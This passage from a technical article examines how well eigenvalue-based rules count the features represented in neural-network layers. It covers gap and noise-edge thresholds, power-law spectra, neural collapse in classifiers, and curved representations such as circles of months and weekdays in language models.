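Eigenvalue ratios are also unreliable at the bottom of the spectrum. When there are fewer inputs than dimensions, or when some units never vary, the last eigenvalues are zero apart from rounding error. Dividing $10^{-8}$ by $10^{-16}$ then gives a ratio far larger than any meaningful one. The analyst has to end the search above these values, and the choice of cutoff can change the estimated number of features.

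Other analysts plot the eigenvalues in order (a scree plot) and look by eye for the elbow where the steep part meets the flat part. A program can approximate this by drawing a straight line from the first point to the last and picking the point farthest from it. In the three-unit example, all three points lie exactly on that line, so there is no elbow.

### Why a power law has no gap

All three rules rely on a point where the spectrum's behavior changes. A power law, $\lambda_j = j^{-\alpha}$, has no such point, because multiplying $j$ by ten divides the eigenvalue by $10^\alpha$ for every $j$.

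For $\alpha = 1$, the difference between neighbours is

$$\frac1j - \frac1{j+1} = \frac{1}{j(j+1)},$$

which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The ratios are 2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on. Both sequences start at their maximum and fall from there, and the same is true for any positive $\alpha$, because the curve only gets flatter. The difference rule and the ratio rule therefore return one for every power law, whatever the exponent and however wide the layer. A result of one from either rule may only mean that the spectrum had no gap.

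The position of the elbow depends on how many eigenvalues the analyst plots. For $\alpha = 1$, the point farthest from the straight line is at the square root of the number plotted, so the elbow is at the 10th eigenvalue in a plot of 100 and at the 30th in a plot of 900. The spectrum has no elbow on logarithmic axes.

Spectra of this kind are common. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) measured the spectrum of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and the spectrum at each layer of three kinds of network given those images. Every layer's spectrum was close to a power law between the 11th and the 200th eigenvalue, both before and after training. The exponent was 1.35 for the images and between 1.13 and 1.34 in the layers of an untrained ResNet-20, a convolutional image network.

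They also prove that a random layer inherits the exponent of its input. If the input is Gaussian with exponent $\alpha > 1$, and the layer applies random weights followed by a polynomial of degree $p$, nearly all the eigenvalues are of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log^{p-1}(j+1)}{j}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The logarithm changes the curve slowly and creates no gap. The proof doesn't cover the activation functions that most networks use, though ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) behaved similarly in the paper's simulations. An untrained layer can therefore have a power-law spectrum just because photographs do, and a feature count based on that spectrum would reflect the photographs more than anything the network had learned.

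### Comparison with shuffled data

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares each eigenvalue with what unrelated variables would give. A common version shuffles each unit's values across the inputs, separately for every unit, so each unit keeps its variance but the units no longer vary together. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times, computes the eigenvalues each time, and keeps the real eigenvalues that exceed, say, 95% of the shuffled ones at the same position when both sets are sorted by size.

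The method needs no estimate of the noise level and automatically accounts for the number of inputs. Its weakness is that shuffling keeps the features' variance in the comparison. If every feature had its own unit and the features were uncorrelated, shuffling would leave the covariance unchanged and parallel analysis would find no features. The noise-free three-unit example comes close to this. Its units have variances 12, 9 and 6, which are also the shuffled eigenvalues when there are many inputs. The first real eigenvalue, 18, exceeds the first shuffled one, 12, but the second real and shuffled eigenvalues are both 9, so whether the rule finds the second feature depends on chance.

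The problem shrinks when features are spread over many units. If the ten-feature layer has 1,000 units that share its total variance of 109 equally, each unit has a variance of 0.109. With 4,000 inputs, the largest shuffled eigenvalue is about 0.25, and the eigenvalues of all ten features exceed it.

With unlimited inputs and units of equal variance, the eigenvalues of the shuffled data all equal the average eigenvalue, so parallel analysis keeps every eigenvalue above the average. For the layer of width 1,000 with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it keeps 133, although the spectrum declines smoothly through that point. The method can show that the units are correlated more than chance would explain, but not that each retained eigenvalue is a separate feature.

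### The noise edge

Random matrix theory gives a formula that can replace the shuffling. Suppose the activations are pure noise, independent and with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The true eigenvalues are then all $\sigma^2$, but those of a sample are not, because among many directions there are always some in which the sampled inputs happen to vary more than average. Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, gives the range in which they fall for large samples, known as the Marchenko–Pastur law:

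$$\sigma^2(1-\sqrt c)^2 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \sigma^2(1+\sqrt c)^2, \qquad c = \frac mN.$$

For a layer of width $m = 1{,}000$ and $N = 4{,}000$ inputs, $c$ is 0.25 and $\sqrt c$ is 0.5, so noise alone produces eigenvalues from $0.25\sigma^2$ to an upper limit of $2.25\sigma^2$, called the noise edge. The rule is to count the eigenvalues above this edge. In a finite sample, the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates slightly and exceeds the edge about one time in six, so it is sensible to raise the threshold by roughly $0.01\sigma^2$ at these sizes.

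Now add a feature. If its variance is $v$ along some direction, the true eigenvalue in that direction is $\ell = \sigma^2 + v$. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved in 2005 that such an eigenvalue separates from the noise only if

$$\ell > \sigma^2(1+\sqrt c).$$

Ettori writes this condition for the added variance $v$, but it applies to the whole eigenvalue, so $v$ itself has to exceed only $\sigma^2\sqrt c$. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, review the theorem, which also predicts where the sample eigenvalue appears once it has separated:

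$$\ell\left(1 + \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{\ell - \sigma^2}\right).$$

In the example the detection threshold is $1.5\sigma^2$. A true eigenvalue of $3\sigma^2$ exceeds it and appears at $3(1 + 0.25/2)\sigma^2$, or about $3.4\sigma^2$, well above the edge of the noise. If the true eigenvalue is only $1.4\sigma^2$, its sample eigenvalue is at the edge and cannot be distinguished from the noise eigenvalues. More inputs reduce $c$, and this eigenvalue becomes detectable when $\sqrt c < 0.4$, which means $c < 0.16$ and $N > 6{,}250$. Even at $N = 10{,}000$, it appears near $1.75\sigma^2$, only slightly above the edge at $1.73\sigma^2$.

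In general, detecting a feature with variance $v$ in a layer of width $m$ requires more than $m(\sigma^2/v)^2$ inputs, so halving the variance quadruples the number needed. A rarely active feature can easily have a variance of $0.01\sigma^2$, and detecting it in a layer of width 1,000 requires more than ten million inputs.

When an eigenvalue is only just above the edge, its sample eigenvector is also a poor estimate of the feature's direction. At $3\sigma^2$ in the example, the squared cosine between the sample eigenvector and the true direction is about 0.83. At $1.6\sigma^2$ it is about 0.22, so the analyst can count the feature, but the eigenvector points mostly in other directions.

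### The optimal hard threshold

In 2014, Gavish and Donoho derived a stricter cut-off for a different purpose, which was to recover a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy with the smallest squared error by keeping the large singular values and setting the rest to zero. Keeping a component restores some signal but also adds noise, because its estimated direction is partly wrong. For a weak component, the noise outweighs the signal, even if the component is clearly present.

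For a square matrix with known noise level, the cut-off for singular values is $4/\sqrt3 \approx 2.31$ times $\sigma\sqrt N$. This is equivalent to a covariance eigenvalue of $5.33\sigma^2$, compared with a noise edge of $4\sigma^2$. In the example with 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 inputs, the cut-off is $3.09\sigma^2$, which corresponds to a true eigenvalue of about $2.7\sigma^2$. The rule therefore discards features with true eigenvalues between $1.5\sigma^2$ and $2.7\sigma^2$, even though they are detectable. It is suitable for cleaning up activations before using them, but it undercounts features.

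If the noise level is unknown, Gavish and Donoho set the cut-off at a multiple of the median singular value, which is 2.858 times the median for a square matrix. This works when noise accounts for most of the singular values, because the median then reflects the noise.

### Choosing the noise level

The noise edge is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so any error in $\sigma^2$ carries over to the edge. Ettori used the edge to shrink trained networks. At each layer, the method estimates $\sigma^2$ from the spectrum of the activations, keeps only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie above the edge, and retrains the smaller network to imitate the previous version. The estimate of $\sigma^2$ starts from a chosen quantile of the eigenvalues. Quantiles near the median gave the best balance of size and accuracy, and higher ones removed too much.

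This choice matters little when the spectrum has a flat noise floor, because most quantiles fall on the floor, but it determines the answer when the spectrum follows a power law. For example, if a sample spectrum from 4,000 inputs has eigenvalues 1, 1/2, …, 1/1,000, setting $\sigma^2$ to the median eigenvalue gives a count of 222. Setting it to the 25th percentile gives 333, and setting it to the 75th gives 111.

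| Rule | Count for 1, 1/2, …, 1/1,000 |
|---|---|
| Largest difference | 1 |
| Largest ratio | 1 |
| Elbow, first 100 eigenvalues plotted | 10 |
| Elbow, first 900 eigenvalues plotted | 30 |
| Noise edge, $\sigma^2$ at the 75th percentile | 111 |
| Shuffled data, unlimited inputs | 133 |
| Gavish and Donoho, noise level from the median | about 150 |
| Noise edge, $\sigma^2$ at the median | 222 |
| Noise edge, $\sigma^2$ at the 25th percentile | 333 |

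Ettori's compression method removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, a language model, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.8% over three tasks. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it removed 48% of the parameters and accuracy rose by 0.7%. This is good evidence that the discarded directions were not needed for those tasks, but weaker evidence that they held no features. Each of the three language tasks has only two possible answers, and a network can lose most of what it represents about language and still choose correctly between them.

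Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, tested directly whether components below the edge matter. They applied the edge to the weight matrices of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, rather than to activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values in each layer's query matrix were above the edge. Setting all singular values above the edge to zero throughout Mistral-7B's attention layers cut its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, from 0.627 to 0.269, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

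Components below the edge can matter too. In the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, Dewage and colleagues set 7,013 randomly chosen components below the edge to zero, just over a quarter of them, and the MMLU score fell from 0.660 to 0.254. They treat the edge as a rough diagnostic, not as proof that everything below it is noise. The formula assumes independent random entries, and trained weights do not fit that assumption. Activations don't fit the noise assumptions either, because $\varepsilon$ is often repeatable rather than random and there is no reason to expect it to have equal variance in every direction.

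### Why $K$ classes give $K-1$ eigenvalues

A classifier offers a test with a known answer. Let $K$ be the number of classes, with equally many inputs in each. For each class, take the average activation vector and subtract the overall average to get a centred class mean $\mu_k$. The covariance then splits into two parts:

$$C = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k\mu_k^\top + C_{\text{within}},$$

where $C_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance of the inputs around their own class mean. The centred means add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most $K-1$ dimensions. If the differences between classes are large compared with the variation within them, the spectrum has $K-1$ large eigenvalues followed by a drop.

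With three classes whose means are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the overall mean is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. The centred means are $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ and its two rearrangements, which form an equilateral triangle in a plane. The part of the covariance due to the class means therefore has eigenvalues 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Without centring, all three eigenvalues would be 1/3, and the count would be three instead of two.

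The missing eigenvalue comes from a dependence between the features. If each class is an on-off feature, exactly one is on for any input, so their values always add up to one. This breaks the condition that no feature's value is an exact linear combination of the others, so a centred covariance counts one feature too few.

Training often produces a clean version of this pattern. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which can occur when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024) summarise its four signs in *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Activations in the last hidden layer gather tightly around their class means. The centred means become equal in length and equally spaced in angle, like the triangle above. The output weights line up with these means, and the network in effect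 assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. In the spectrum, the tight clusters make all but $K-1$ eigenvalues small, and the equal spacing makes those $K-1$ equal.

### Early tests on the loss Hessian

In the first tests of gap rules on classifiers, Sagun and colleagues studied the Hessian of the loss rather than the activation covariance. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the training error with respect to every pair of weights, which measure how sharply the error curves in each direction. They argued that near the end of training, the Hessian is roughly an average of products of per-example gradients, scaled to the loss. If the gradients cluster by class, the Hessian should have about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes.

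In one study, small networks of 4,000 to 5,500 weights were trained to tell apart 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 random clusters of points, with one cluster per class. Large eigenvalues were then counted using the largest difference between consecutive eigenvalues, the largest ratio between them, or a cut-off chosen from the elbow of the eigenvalue plot. In one run with five clusters, the difference rule gave a count of 2 and the ratio rule gave 17.

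That run used the tanh activation function, with which the rules generally did badly. For 10 and 20 clusters, the difference rule gave 2 and 3. The rules did much better with ReLU. Over 15 runs, the difference rule came within one of the true number 11 times and was exactly right 6 times, but its large misses gave 2 or 4 for 10 or 20 clusters. The ratio rule came within two 13 times but was never exactly right. The elbow came within one 13 times. The rules disagreed with each other even though these were well-behaved artificial data with a known number of clusters.

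In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) explains that the Hessian is awkward to analyze because it mixes all the layers and combines the activations with backpropagated errors. Papyan recommends studying the activations of individual layers instead.

### The class count in activation spectra

Nam and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of last-hidden-layer activations in several image classifiers. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had one very large eigenvalue, then nine of similar size, then a sharp drop after the tenth. They didn't centre the activations, and the first eigenvector corresponded to an almost constant output, so the first eigenvalue reflected the overall mean and the other nine matched the dimensions that ten class means should span around it. They counted the first eigenvalue as exactly one dimension in the effective-rank formula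 and got 10.47. The pattern appeared after five passes through the training data, but accuracy kept improving long after that.

They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, using 10, 20 and then all 100 classes. The drop came after the 10th, 20th and 100th eigenvalue respectively. This is stronger evidence than the CIFAR-10 result alone, because the drop moved with the number of classes while the kind of image and the architecture stayed the same. They don't explain a small step that also appeared at twice the class count in the runs with 10 and 20 classes.

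Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, found the same drop after the tenth eigenvalue in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, again without centring. To defend against adversarial inputs, they kept the ten eigenvectors that contributed most to each class's output and removed the rest. In networks trained on adversarial inputs, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. In the network with standard training, it fell from 95.3% to 88.5%, so the directions removed there still carried information about the class.

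Paquette and colleagues' spectra also suggest that the eigenvalues below the drop keep decaying instead of forming a flat noise floor. Their networks had ten classes, and they started their fit at the 11th eigenvalue, just past those that ten class means can produce. From there to the 200th, the last-layer eigenvalues of each trained network followed a power law, with exponents from 1.40 to 1.53. A gap rule applied to such a layer might return nine or ten, while a noise-edge rule's result would depend on the choice of $\sigma^2$, as in the table.

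### Networks without a gap

Nam and colleagues call the pattern with a drop at the class count the minimal feature regime. Many networks don't reach it. A four-layer fully connected network, also trained on CIFAR-10, had an effective rank of 129.9 and a spectrum that fell too gradually for anyone to infer that there were ten classes. Nam and colleagues call this the extended feature regime.

They also measured how many of the eigenvector directions each network's output depended on. The result was 10.07 for the ResNet-18, in line with the eigenvalues, and 34.6 for the fully connected network, about a quarter of the effective rank. Much of the variance in the fully connected network's last hidden layer was therefore in directions that the output hardly used. A count that includes those directions might still be a fair count of what the layer represents, but it is a poor guide to what the network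 uses.

The regime depends on the network, data and training settings together. Fully connected networks reached the minimal regime on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits. The ResNet-18 was in the extended regime when trained on only 1,000 images and in the minimal regime when trained on 5,000. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 network was in the minimal regime with batch normalisation (a step that rescales each unit's values during training) but far from it without that step, even though both versions classified over 94% of the training images correctly.

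Networks that perform the same task can have different spectra. Nam and colleagues trained one convolutional network on MNIST in the usual way and another with its hidden layers frozen at their random starting values, so that only the output layer could learn. Both classified every training image correctly and did reasonably well on new ones. The first had ten large eigenvalues, matching the number of digits, and an effective rank of 11.2. The second had an effective rank of 118.8, and its spectrum was roughly a power law after the first eigenvalue.

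### Outputs rather than properties of the image

Two further experiments by Nam and colleagues show what the number of eigenvalues before a drop measures. In the first, they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The ResNet-18 memorised the labels, and its spectrum again dropped after the tenth eigenvalue. Images with the same label had nothing visual in common, so the ten large eigenvalues reflected the ten answers that training required rather than ten learned properties of images, such as "has wings".

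The other experiment compared two ResNet-18s on MNIST with different output formats. One chose among ten classes, while the other output the digit as a single number, so that 6.8 counted as a 7. The first used ten eigenvectors and the second used one, apart from the constant. Nam and colleagues conclude that the output dimension, not the number of classes, sets the minimum.

Under the additive model, both counts are defensible. The first network represents ten on-off features, while the second may represent only one, the digit's value, which moves the activations along a single line. But both networks distinguish the same ten digits, so an eigenvalue count doesn't measure how many distinctions a network makes.

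The success of gap rules on classifiers is therefore limited. In the last hidden layer of a well-trained classifier, a gap rule can recover the number of outputs, which the analyst already knows. The network presumably uses many other properties, such as ears and fur to recognise a cat, but by the last layer training may have removed most of the variation that does not help to separate the classes.

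### When the class eigenvalues disappear

Papyan examined every layer of a fully connected network with eight layers and 2,048 units per hidden layer. To find the cause of the large eigenvalues, Papyan projected the class means out of the uncentred activations and recomputed the spectrum. In the later layers, the top $K$ eigenvalues dropped towards the rest, which barely changed. The largest of the $K$ had come from the overall mean. This test is more convincing than matching the number of large eigenvalues to the number of classes, because it shows that the class means produced them.

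In the early layers, the class means already differed, but their eigenvalues were too small to stand out, so there were no outliers to remove. These eigenvalues separated from the rest only gradually with depth. A gap rule applied to an early layer would not have detected the classes.

Papyan concludes that researchers should measure class means directly instead of relying on eigenvalues, and warns that the large eigenvalues no longer stand out in two situations. The first is when a layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes. All the eigenvalues may then be large, leaving none to form a background. This is normally true of language models if we treat each possible next token as a class, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens but their layers have only a few thousand dimensions. The second is when the class means are too small, even if there are few classes.

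The detection threshold shows how large they have to be. Suppose the $K$ class means are equally spaced, with a distance $d$ between any two, and the variation within each class is noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Each of the $K-1$ class eigenvalues is then $\sigma^2 + d^2/(2K)$. To stand out from the noise, this has to exceed $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt c)$, so the distance has to satisfy

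$$d > \sigma\sqrt{2K\sqrt c}.$$

With 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 inputs, class means must be more than about $3.2\sigma$ apart for 10 classes, or $10\sigma$ for 100, before their eigenvalues separate from the noise. If 100 classes are $9\sigma$ apart, their eigenvalues merge with the noise and leave no gap in the spectrum. Yet a classifier that knew the class means would be right more than 99.9% of the time, because noise would have to move an input $4.5\sigma$ towards another class, half the distance between them, to cause an error.

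Measuring the class means directly avoids this problem, but it requires a list of the classes and a label for every input. No such list exists for most features in a language model.

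## Correlated, curved and multi-dimensional features

Counting features from the eigenvalues can give the wrong number even when a layer has no noise, unlimited inputs and plenty of spare dimensions. Features that vary together lower the count, while a single variable can raise it if changing that variable moves the activations along a curve instead of a straight line.

### Features that vary together

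Take two features of equal variance $v$ along perpendicular directions, and let the correlation between their values be $\rho$. Within the plane of the two directions, the covariance is

$$C = v\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $v(1+\rho)$ and $v(1-\rho)$. The eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two feature directions, so neither matches a feature. The participation ratio is $2/(1+\rho^2)$, which falls from 2 for uncorrelated features to 1.10 at $\rho = 0.9$. The effective rank at that correlation is 1.22.

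Overlapping feature directions have the same effect on the spectrum as correlations between features. An analyst who finds eigenvalues of $1.9v$ and $0.1v$ can't tell whether the features are correlated, their directions overlap, or one has 19 times the variance of the other.

In a large group, even weak correlations matter. For $n$ features of equal variance along perpendicular directions, with a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, the participation ratio is

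$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}.$$

When every pair of features has correlation $\rho$, the participation ratio never exceeds $1/\rho^2$, however many features there are. With 1,000 features, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the ratio to 91, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 11. The effective rank falls less, to 690 for a correlation of 0.1, because 999 of the 1,000 eigenvalues are still equal.

Threshold rules can still find correlated features, but they need more data. For two features with variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, the smaller eigenvalue exceeds the noise by $v(1-\rho)$ instead of $v$. The number of inputs needed to detect a component is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so at $\rho = 0.9$, finding the second feature takes 100 times as many inputs as it would without the correlation.

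The correlation also depends on which inputs the analyst chooses. Suppose a network has separate directions for "written in French" and "about cooking". If nearly all the French texts in the sample are recipes, and few of the other texts are, the two features count as roughly one. Adding French news and English recipes would raise the count without any change to the network.

### How small networks store correlated features

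So far each correlated feature has had its own perpendicular direction. To test when networks learn this arrangement, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on bundles of features that switch on together, as fur, ears and eyes might in pictures of animals. When there was room, the networks stored a bundle's features along nearly perpendicular directions. With less room, they stored them along directions that were close together, and with even less, they stored only the bundle's first principal component.

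They demonstrated the collapse with six features in three pairs. The features in each pair were always active together, but their values were otherwise independent. When the features were rarely active, the network arranged all six in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became active more often, each pair merged into one direction, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and the network discarded the difference, $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. The sum is worth keeping because it holds most of the variance. For a pair active on half of the inputs, the correlation is 0.6 and the sum holds 80% of the pair's variance.

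A count of one is correct if $a$ and $b$ have collapsed onto one direction, since nothing downstream could recover them separately, but wrong if they lie on perpendicular directions. If noise hides the smaller eigenvalue, the two cases can't be told apart from the eigenvalues.

Prieto and colleagues examined the choice between principal components and superposition in more detail. They trained small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and then rebuild it) on 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, so that each feature occurred most often with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network used the top principal components, which place the 12 features on a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the ReLU in its output removed the interference. At 12 dimensions, the features no longer formed a circle,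 and each had its own direction perpendicular to the others.

Weight decay favours projecting features onto their principal components. Storing $n$ features at full strength in $m$ dimensions and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that sum to about $n$, while projecting onto the top $m$ components requires a sum of only $m$. For 12 features in two dimensions, the sums are about 12 and 2. If a layer has learned this projection, the eigenvalues of its activation covariance are the $m$ largest eigenvalues of the feature covariance, so an eigenvalue count reflects the correlations in the data rather than the number of input features.

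Prieto and colleagues found both strategies in autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text, where each of the 10,000 features was the presence of a common word. The directions for the 12 month names formed a circle in their top two principal components. But a linear decoder could recover the individual months with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98. This would be impossible if the directions lay in a plane, so the smaller components were also needed to tell the months apart.

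Correlation can make it unclear whether a layer represents a feature. The autoencoder recovered almost none of "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the $R^2$ for "Beatles" was above 0.5 because related words, such as the band members' surnames, contributed to the reconstruction.

### One variable, many eigenvalues

Now let a layer represent a single angle $\theta$, spread evenly around the circle, through its first five harmonics:

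$$h = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \left(\cos(k\theta)\,u_k + \sin(k\theta)\,v_k\right),$$

where the ten vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ are perpendicular and of length one. Every sine and cosine has variance 1/2, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The covariance therefore has ten equal eigenvalues of 1/2, and every soft count gives exactly 10. Yet the activations lie on a single closed curve, and one number determines all ten coordinates. The coordinates are uncorrelated but completely dependent on each other, and a covariance matrix records only linear dependence.

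The extra harmonics make similar values easier for a later layer to distinguish. Two nearby angles are about 7.4 ($\sqrt{55}$) times as far apart on this curve as on a circle of radius one, while the activation vectors are only 2.2 times as long.

Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation with two coordinates shows that training can flatten a curved representation. The scrambled inputs were cosines of various frequencies, so they already lay on a curved surface. In the untrained network, the surface remained curved, roughly like a saddle, which accounts for the long tail of its spectrum. The top two components held 13.8% and 11.5% of the variance, which puts the participation ratio between 8 and 31 even though the layer depends on only two variables. Training with weight decay turned the surface into a flat sheet, so two components then held almost all the variance.

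Their explanation is that reading a coordinate from a low-variance direction takes large output weights, so penalizing large weights favours putting the coordinates in high-variance directions. Six pretrained image models they tested on generated scenes fell between the two extremes. A count for such a model would depend on both the number of variables and how far training has flattened their representations.

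### Curves and spheres in language models

Months offer a case where theory predicts the harmonics. In Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, the starting point is that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. A matrix of co-occurrences with this symmetry has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors, and word embeddings inherit them. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, over a typical length $\tau$ (with the whole year having length 2), the $k$th harmonic contributes two equal eigenvalues proportional to

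$$\frac{1}{1 + \pi^2\tau^2k^2}.$$

The first pair makes the circle, and later pairs add ripples to it. When $\tau$ is large, the eigenvalues fall roughly as $1/k^2$. The participation ratio is then 5 for a finely divided cycle and 4.6 for twelve months, even though time of year is a single variable. Karkada and colleagues found that their predictions matched both word embeddings and the activations of a large language model. The circle also appeared in word embeddings trained without any sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the season.

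A model can also use such a curve to count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components held 95% of the variance among the averages. The averages trace a twisting curve through those six dimensions. Replacing the activation within this subspace changed the predicted line breaks, so the model uses the curve.

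There are at least three defensible ways to count the features in the same representation. The representation encodes one variable, occupies about six dimensions, and can be described by a sparse autoencoder-like dictionary with ten features, each active over its own range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues explain the six dimensions as a compromise, because one dimension would leave neighbouring counts too close together and 150 perpendicular dimensions would use too much of the layer.

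Curved representations can involve more than one variable. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that models place celestial objects on a sphere, where two numbers specify a position. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) derives this geometry from the symmetry of word statistics, as Karkada and colleagues did for the months of the year, but with spherical harmonics instead of sines and cosines. Spherical harmonics come in groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on, so a representation that uses the first three groups would have 15 non-zero eigenvalues even though it encodes only two variables.

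### Intrinsic dimension

Estimators of intrinsic dimension are meant to ignore curvature by using only small neighbourhoods, where a smooth curve is nearly straight. TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures the distance from each activation vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and takes the ratio $\mu$ of the larger distance to the smaller. If the points lie on a $d$-dimensional surface and their density is roughly constant nearby, the probability that $\mu$ exceeds $x$ is $x^{-d}$. The median ratio is therefore 2 on a curve and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimate of $d$ is the number of points divided by the sum of $\ln\mu$. For the angle with five harmonics, the estimate would be close to 1, given enough inputs and little noise.

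This is the number of variables that can change continuously around a typical input, which still differs from the number of features. If a layer has 1,000 continuous-valued features but each input activates only five, the activations near any one input form a five-dimensional patch, and the estimate is about 5. On-off features don't add to the estimate, because their values produce isolated points. With ten on-off features and no noise, many inputs share exactly the same activation, so the nearest distance is zero and the ratio is undefined. Adding a little noise makes the ratio defined, but the estimate then measures the dimension of the noise.

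### One weekday feature or seven

The best-known curved representation is the circle of weekdays. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues looked for features that need several dimensions by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions. In GPT-2, they found groups that arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

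"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds. A continuous circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because knowing one narrows the other down to two values.

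To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. This suggests that the models represent the day of the week as one two-dimensional feature.

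Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed using continuity to distinguish one multi-dimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional ones. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for a single feature. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Wurgaft and colleagues later moved activations gradually around the circle and found that the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

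Both results look weaker after *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated them with more controls, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas adjacent days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They also asked the model to predict a train's departure hour while moving the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

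Moving the activation changed the output smoothly only in a late layer, close to the output. In layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. Activations for sentences that were ambiguous between two days mostly stayed in line with one of the two and moved towards the centre of the circle, so they did not fill the gaps between days either.

This is good evidence that the models treat weekdays as seven separate states, though some of it is less direct because part of the step pattern came from the output scores for the weekday names themselves. Gupta and colleagues also note that weekdays are unusually likely to be represented as separate states because there are only seven of them. They leave colour, which varies continuously, to later work.

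The number of features is ambiguous even when the states are separate. The same seven points could come from one variable with seven possible values or from seven on-off features of which exactly one is active. Engels and colleagues' strict definition would support counting seven, because any two isolated points lie on a line and can be split off as a part with fewer dimensions, but in practice they use a softer score.

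Prieto and colleagues suggest asking why the circle is there. They distinguish features that mark the presence of something, such as the word "March", from features that hold a value, such as a coordinate. The months in their autoencoders were 12 presence features, arranged in a circle because neighbouring months occur together in text. A similar-looking circle appeared in a network trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, although the inputs had no such correlations. That circle came from pairs of coordinates, because the network computed with sines and cosines. Keeping only the sine and cosine components preserved 94% accuracy, and removing them left 3%.

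Seven equally common weekdays evenly spaced on a flat circle give two equal eigenvalues. Ripples in the circle can add more, but seven centred points span at most six dimensions. An eigenvalue count therefore can't return one, for the variable, or seven, for its values. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) showed that sparse autoencoders can cover a single circle with dozens of latents, so they don't settle the matter either. For the three circles in GPT-2, counting variables gives three features and counting values gives $7 + 12 + 100 = 119$. If the circles were perfectly flat, they would add six eigenvalues to the spectrum.

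## More features than dimensions

Correlated and curved features distort an eigenvalue count, but an analyst can sometimes correct for them, for example by choosing more varied inputs. No correction exists when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A covariance matrix is consistent with any number of features equal to or greater than its rank, so two layers of width ten can have identical spectra even if one represents ten features and the other ten thousand.

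### One covariance, any number of features

In the additive model with no noise, $C = W\Sigma_f W^\top$. A product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors, and $W$ has $n$ columns, so the rank of $C$ is at most $n$. A covariance of rank 50 therefore requires at least 50 features. The rank is also at most $m$, because $C$ is an $m$ by $m$ matrix.

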